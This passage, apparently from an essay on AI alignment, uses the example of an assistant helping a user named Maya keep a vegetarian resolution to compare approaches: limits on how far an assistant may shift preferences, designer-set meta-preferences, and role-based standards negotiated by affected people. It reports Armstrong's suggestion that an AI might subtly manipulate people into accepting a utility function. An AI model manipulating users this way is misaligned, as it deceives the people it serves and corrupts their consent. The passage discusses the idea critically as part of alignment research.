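The assistant may shift Maya's preferences away from where they would have gone anyway, but only by a limited amount at each step and by no more than B in total. A small enough B would stop a long campaign against her resolution. It would also stop a long campaign to help her keep it, even one she had asked for, because the formula measures how far her preferences move and not whether she wanted them to.

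The proposal also says that the system shouldn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate, and that it should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. The first limit would at least stop the assistant from lying to Maya about how chickens live. *Constructive Alignment* calls all these limits meta-preferences, but the system's designers would set them. Maya's own meta-preference might be that nobody should try to change her mind about meat, while she is happy for anyone to change her mind about opera.

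Armstrong expected people to reject a utility function that a machine announced as their true preferences, simply because it came from a machine, so he suggested involving them in its construction. He also wondered whether, if the function was fairly safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. Their endorsement would then no longer be evidence that the function was right.

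### Standards for the assistant's job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards for its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. They don't think a system should aim to satisfy its user's preferences, even corrected ones. We already judge human professionals by such standards. A good pharmacist follows the standards of her profession without trying to work out a customer's complete utility function. Those standards require her to fill a valid prescription and to warn the customer if it could react badly with another medicine.

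Such a system could handle Maya's resolution well. People might agree that a personal assistant should remember the rules its users set for themselves, apply them when it chooses on their behalf, and let users change them. This standard doesn't mention animals, so people can accept it without sharing Maya's view of meat. The butcher might want it too, because he has resolved not to drink on weekdays. The assistant could record Maya's resolution in her own words, separately from her tastes, and use the standard to decide when her lunchtime order overrides the resolution.

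The outcome depends on who negotiates. Delivery companies earn money when people give in at lunchtime, so they might press for a standard that makes assistants always follow the user's latest instruction. Most users who have never asked an assistant to hold them to a commitment might not object. Maya's assistant would then remember her resolution but ignore it. To prevent this, the negotiators would have to protect commitments that matter a lot to a few people and hardly at all to everyone else, which majorities often fail to do.

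They would also have to decide which resolutions an assistant should refuse to help with. The father could ask his assistant to block his son's number and to talk him out of calling whenever he weakened. A standard that protected every personal rule would require the assistant to do both. People would probably agree that he can block the number himself, but his son should have a say in whether the assistant argues against the call.
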